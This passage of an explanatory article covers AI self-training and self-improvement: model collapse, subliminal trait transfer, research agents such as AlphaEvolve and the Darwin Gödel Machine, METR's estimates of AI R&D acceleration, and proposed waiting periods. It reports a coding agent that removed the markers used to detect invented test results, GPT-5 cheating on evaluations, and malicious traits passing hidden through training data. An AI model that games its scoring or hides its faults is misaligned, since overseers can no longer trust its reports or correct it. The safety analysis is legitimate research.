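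The counting edit is closer to learning. For each layer, the program calculates what the instructions add to its output, then fits 65 neurons to reproduce that addition without the instructions. It then refits these neurons on the edited model's own answers. The edit changes 0.23% of the weights. One test image showed a car logo with five rings instead of the usual four. The original model answered "four" in all ten runs, and the fully edited model answered "five" in six of seven. The edited model's written reasoning often mentioned an instruction to trust direct observation, although the prompt contained none.

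Zhang and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but the original model, not the edited one, proposes every addition. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems that revise and reuse their own updater, as Han and colleagues do, and points out that several methods with the name have a fixed updater. By this definition, BaseRSI doesn't qualify, but SEAL does in a limited way, because the model produced in round one writes the self-edits for round two. Neither method kept improving for long, as SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds and BaseRSI's last six cycles yielded no further edits.

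### Where new information enters

The data processing inequality implies that a model trained on unchecked samples of its own text can't learn a fact that was in neither its weights nor its prompts. In each successful case above, the training process also used information from outside.

| Method | What comes from outside | What decides which outputs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Questions and answers | Agreement with the answer key |
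| SEAL, passages | Passages, questions and answers | The updated model's accuracy |
| SEAL, puzzles | Example puzzles and one hidden solution | Whether the updated model solves the puzzle |
| BaseRSI | Images, questions and answers | A gain in accuracy on separate questions |

A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information on average. It reaches that maximum when the model succeeds half the time, but contains only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. This also helps explain why STaR stalls on hard questions and why its hints, which supply the whole answer, help. In other systems, the outside information comes from a verifier or an environment.

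BaseRSI includes a small comparison of two checks for accepting an addition. The usual, stricter check requires the addition to help on average even when any one benchmark is left out. When Zhang and colleagues required only a higher overall average, one more addition passed, and the final score on the new benchmarks was 68.8% instead of 70.7%.

Without an answer key, a model can treat its most common answer to a question as the right one. If it answers correctly 60% of the time, training on that answer pushes its accuracy on the question towards 100%. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the same training makes it consistently wrong. This method can raise average accuracy if the most common answer is usually right, but it only reinforces what the model already tends to say. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh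 Shafayat and colleagues found that it quickly matched training with real answers on maths problems, but that with further training the reward could favour answers that were confident and wrong.

A model can also grade its own work. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) lists the known problems with this: models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, they have systematic biases as judges, and optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true one. Zweiger and colleagues likewise argue that a model's ability to evaluate limits what such methods can achieve. For unlabelled text, they propose having the model write exam questions while it can still see the passage, which would at least tie the check to an outside source.

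### Shrinking variance

Repeated training on generated data can lose information even when none of the generated answers are wrong. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. The simplest case is a bell curve, or Gaussian, where the model learns only two numbers, the mean and the variance (a measure of spread).

Draw 100 samples from a Gaussian with variance 1 and fit a new Gaussian to them. Then draw 100 samples from the new one, discard the old samples, and repeat. The standard fit, maximum likelihood, measures the spread around the samples' own mean, which always lies closer to them than the true mean does. On average, this makes the variance slightly too small:

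expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance

After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical chain loses more, because a few chains that keep much more of their variance raise the average. By a standard approximation, half of all chains end below about 13%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance eventually goes to zero. Larger samples delay the loss. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37%.

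Language models train on enormous samples, but they can still lose rare items, which disappear faster than the overall spread. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model gives it a probability of zero, it never returns. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites work suggesting that languages with little text could therefore be affected earlier and more severely than others.

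People also often prefer a model's more typical outputs, and selecting for these reduces variance. If each generation's samples have only 90% of the variance that the model learned, about 35% remains after ten generations, however large the samples are. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports a simulation in which biased sampling made the variance collapse quickly even with 10,000 samples per generation. It proposes changing the loss to give more weight to the tails of the distribution.

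### Keeping the old data

The collapse described above depends on throwing the old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this is unrealistic, because new text joins the old text on the internet instead of replacing it. They proved for linear regression that the error stays bounded if each generation trains on the original data plus all the data generated so far. Their experiments with language and image models gave similar results.

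The Gaussian case shows why. Suppose each generation adds 100 samples to the pool, and the next fit uses the whole pool. By generation k the pool holds 100k samples, so a new batch can move its mean only a little, and the expected variance is multiplied by

1 − 1/(100k²)

The factors are 0.99, 0.9975, 0.9989 and so on, and they approach 1 so quickly that their product stays above 0.983. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 98.4% of the original instead of 37%, even though 99% of the data are synthetic.

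This works partly because the pool of data keeps growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse to the randomness that each new sample adds, and shows that increasing the sample size can limit it even when the old data are discarded. If the first sample has n items and each later sample is twice as large as the one before, the average squared error in the estimated mean of a Gaussian never exceeds 2/n. If the sample size stays constant, the error grows with every generation. But larger samples take more computation to train on. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise in which they kept all the data but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. The models got worse slowly, without the explosive decline that occurs when new data replace the old.

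By 2026, few researchers disputed that full replacement leads to collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes the resulting loss of variance as proven to be inevitable for models of any size. Researchers still disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether synthetic data prevent a model from improving as it would with real data alone, and find that even a small share can do so. Both results can be true, because a model's performance may stabilize at a worse level than it could have reached. For image generators, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also treats adding the original and earlier data as a partial remedy, and reports that selecting a good subset of the combined data helps further.

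None of these results rules out cycles like STaR, which keep the original questions and answers and check every output. The Gaussian loop has no such check. But a check on answers preserves only their correctness. If the model has two valid ways to solve a problem and rarely uses one, STaR's filter does not prevent that method from disappearing.

### Traits in lists of numbers

A model can also pass on traits through outputs whose meaning is unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

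Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with 0% for the original model and under 1% for students of harmless teachers. The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. It also failed when the student only read the numbers in its prompt, so the effect depends on training.

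A model with two weights shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Let the model's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the trait be a high w₁. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (1, 0). The student then learns to copy the teacher's output on a single input, (1, 1), where that output is 1. Gradient descent changes both of the student's weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). The student has gained half of the teacher's increase in w₁ without training on (1, 0), the input that would reveal w₁ directly. A student that starts at (5, −3) outputs 2 on (1, 1). Training it to output 1 moves its weights to (4.5, −3.5), so its w₁ falls instead of rising.

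Cloud and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Let Δ_T be a small gradient step that the teacher takes from the shared starting weights, and let J contain the slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on any inputs at all. The teacher's outputs change by about J Δ_T. A student that takes a small step towards those outputs, with squared error as the loss, moves by

Δ_S = s × Jᵀ J Δ_T

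where s is a positive step size. The overlap between the two movements is then

Δ_S · Δ_T = s × ‖J Δ_T‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher, and if the overlap is above zero, a small enough step also lowers the loss that the teacher was trained on. The proof covers only one small step from identical weights. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the theorem makes the effect plausible without predicting how strong it will be.

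Researchers later tested what carries the trait in practice. Amir Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some words and numbers are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Telling a model that it loved one of those numbers increased its preference for owls. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that such entanglement isn't necessary. They traced the transfer to a small share of tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer. They also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

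Self-training cycles are unusually vulnerable to this because the teacher and student nearly always share their starting weights. In STaR, every round fine-tunes the same pretrained model on text from a fine-tuned version of it. Checking the answers offers little protection. In another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a malicious teacher wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and the researchers kept only harmless-looking solutions with the right answer. Students trained on these solutions still became more malicious.

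## Research agents that study past runs and design the next one

In STaR and SEAL, people write the training program and the model supplies some of the data. A research agent can rewrite the program itself. The agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit code and start jobs, and it works in a cycle:

1. It reads the current code and the scores, logs or notes of earlier attempts.
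2. It proposes a change to the code.
3. A separate program runs the changed code and computes a score.
4. The system records the result, usually keeps the change if it helped, and starts again.

Research agents act as the outer loop of meta-learning, with a language model instead of a gradient guiding the changes. A learned optimizer's outer loop adjusts the numbers in a fixed design, while an agent can change anything that can be written as code. Three well-known examples are AlphaEvolve from Google DeepMind, the Darwin Gödel Machine from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, and autoresearch from the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy.

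| System | What the agent reads | What it may change | What judges the change | Do the agent's own weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Earlier programs and their scores | Marked parts of a program | A scoring program that the user supplies | Not during the search, but its code helps train later Gemini models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Logs of coding tasks it attempted | Its own prompts, tools and workflow | Coding benchmarks | No |
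| autoresearch | The training program and the log of past runs | The training program of a small model | That model's loss on held-out text | No |

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Alexander Novikov and colleagues presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system stores every scored program in a database and puts a selection of them into the prompt for the next attempt. Two Gemini models write the edits, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. The selection includes programs other than the current best, so the search can return to an approach that looked worse at first.

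In one task, AlphaEvolve improved a training procedure that searches for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of single numbers. The procedure searches by using gradient descent to lower a loss, and AlphaEvolve rewrote its program, including the starting values, loss and update rule. For 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that takes 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

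AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by speeding up the multiplication of large matrices. Chips multiply these matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles, using half of a collection of real shapes for the search and the other half as a test. The rule made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time.

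Gemini models therefore helped to train later Gemini models, mainly by making the same training faster. A better tile size does not change what a model learns from a batch, so it makes the next Gemini better at writing code only if Google uses the saved time for more training. Ten more savings of this size would shorten training by about 10%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that the feedback from one version to the next takes months.

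### An archive of coding agents

Ten years after the self-referential network, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite was useful. Nobody has a practical way to prove this for an agent built on a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with tests.

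One system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and some Python code around it. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A language model reads the log of a task the parent attempted and suggests an improvement, which the parent makes by editing its own code. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

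Any agent in the archive can be chosen as a parent, but those with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be chosen. Population-based training, by contrast, overwrites weak runs. The archive proved useful because the best agent's ancestors included some that scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of solved problems had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The search did less well when the original agent made all the edits or when only the latest version could be used to produce new ones.

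The first of these controls is close to the equal-start test that Han and colleagues require for "verified improver gain", their highest level of evidence. But the two searches only start from the same agent and soon edit different agents, so better editing cannot account for the whole final gap.

Using a newer model made a bigger difference than editing the agent's code. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. In the month the paper came out, Anthropic reported a score of over 70% on the same benchmark for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The edits also helped when the researchers ran the agent with other models.

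### Twelve experiments an hour

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a few files that run the research cycle on a single GPU. One file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the whole training program for a small language model, and the agent may change this program in any way, from the number of layers to the update rule. People write the third file, a page of instructions in plain English.

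Each run trains for five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of held-out text, so it stays comparable if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. The agent keeps a change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. The log lists failures as well as successes.

Karpathy let an agent work on a 12-layer model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 lowered the loss. Applied together to a 24-layer model, the successful changes cut the training time needed to match the older model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Some corrected oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention layers.

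The test on the larger model matters because a search that keeps every new best score also keeps changes that scored well by chance. If 100 changes had no effect and their scores differed only by noise, the agent would still keep about four of them on average, and the best score would look better than it should by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Very short runs also favour changes that help early in training, which is again the problem of crossing learning curves.

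Such systems also sometimes optimise the score instead of the goal. Jenny Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop agents from inventing the results of tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes many cases of GPT-5 cheating during its tests (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Denying agents access to the scoring code prevents only the crudest forms of such cheating.

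### What the tests of research ability show

Leading AI companies now use agents in developing their largest models, but outsiders see little of that work. Some public evidence comes from testing models on tasks that resemble AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On largely software-based tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check.

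On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who took the same tests. They are also improving at work that is harder to score, but from a lower level. METR staff found none of the new evaluations they asked models to design useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

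The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate Epoch (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). AlphaEvolve and autoresearch avoid much of this weakness because people choose the problem and the score. An agent that directs its own research would also need to judge which experiments are worth running.

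### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A model can do well on such tests without speeding up a laboratory's research. The most detailed evidence on whether models do speed it up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

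METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

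The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

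The 80% is the weakest of these figures, because Anthropic can't be compared with a version of itself that works without AI. Employees' impressions can also be badly wrong. In a METR trial from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

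Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the scores of unreleased internal models could not be read that way.

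Anthropic's own estimates have been close to METR's. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

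### No acceleration at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although it also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

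Both statements can be true. If research would otherwise have slowed to 80% of its old pace and AI made it 25% faster, the pace would stay the same even though AI was a major factor in progress. Google has published nothing that would show whether this happened, and the two statements may refer to different periods or reflect loose wording in an interview.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is too broad. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, models speed up calculations on chips or write code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

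Chen and colleagues' narrower definition requires that the updater be revised, but it allows a fixed procedure to make the revisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this definition because each agent edits the code that later agents use for editing. A whole laboratory can also meet it, with people and models together as the updater. Meeting the definition therefore does not show whether progress is getting faster or how much of the work people still do.

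### What one version passes to the next

Safety researchers worry about this loop partly because of its speed. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson argues that accelerated progress could greatly increase the risks from misuse, social disruption, concentration of power and loss of control. Laboratories would have less time to notice and fix a problem before the next model arrived. Davidson recommends that laboratories watch for early signs of acceleration by tracking the pace of software progress, testing models on research tasks and measuring how much AI helps employees. They should have protective measures, such as outside oversight and better security, in place by the time those signs appear.

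By that standard, Anthropic may already be late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

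The other worry is that faults may be inherited. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child starts with its parent's code, so the descendants of an agent without detection markers would lack them too. Models in a laboratory can influence their successors in more ways. A model that writes training code can introduce a bug, one that grades answers can reward its own bad habits, and one that writes training data can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data, as the owl-loving model did with its lists of numbers.

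If a model that tends to hide its mistakes helps to grade its successor's training answers, it may approve answers that hide mistakes, so the successor learns the same habit. If the successor then helps to check the model after it, each version makes the fault harder to find. This argument rests mostly on how the loop works, and researchers have not traced the pattern through several generations of frontier models. But it explains why tests that no model in the chain helped to write are so valuable. Saved records also help researchers trace faults. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive stores every agent's parent, so researchers can find the version where a fault first appeared and restart from an earlier one.

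### A 14-day wait

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A second essay, from 30 November, proposes a legally required waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially.

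Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

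A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because the older model keeps working in the meantime. If research would go s times as fast with the new model, the older one needs 14 days for work that would otherwise take 14/s days. Each wait then costs

delay = 14 × (1 − 1/s) days

This comes to 2.8 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, 7 days if it doubles the pace and 12.6 days if it raises the pace tenfold. The rule would therefore have little effect while each model is a modest improvement, and the most effect when models speed up research dramatically. It also depends on a clear line between capabilities research and other work. Fixing a bug in the training code, for instance, could count as either.

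*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold. The forecasts are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume the rule stays in force as progress accelerates.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
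|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The forecast for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Postponing the pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

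Lifland welcomes the 14-day rule, partly as practice for longer waits, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, so this would probably require an international agreement, and Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

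Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher and calls the offer inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, but if each generation doubled the pace of research, the actual delay would be six weeks by the formula above.
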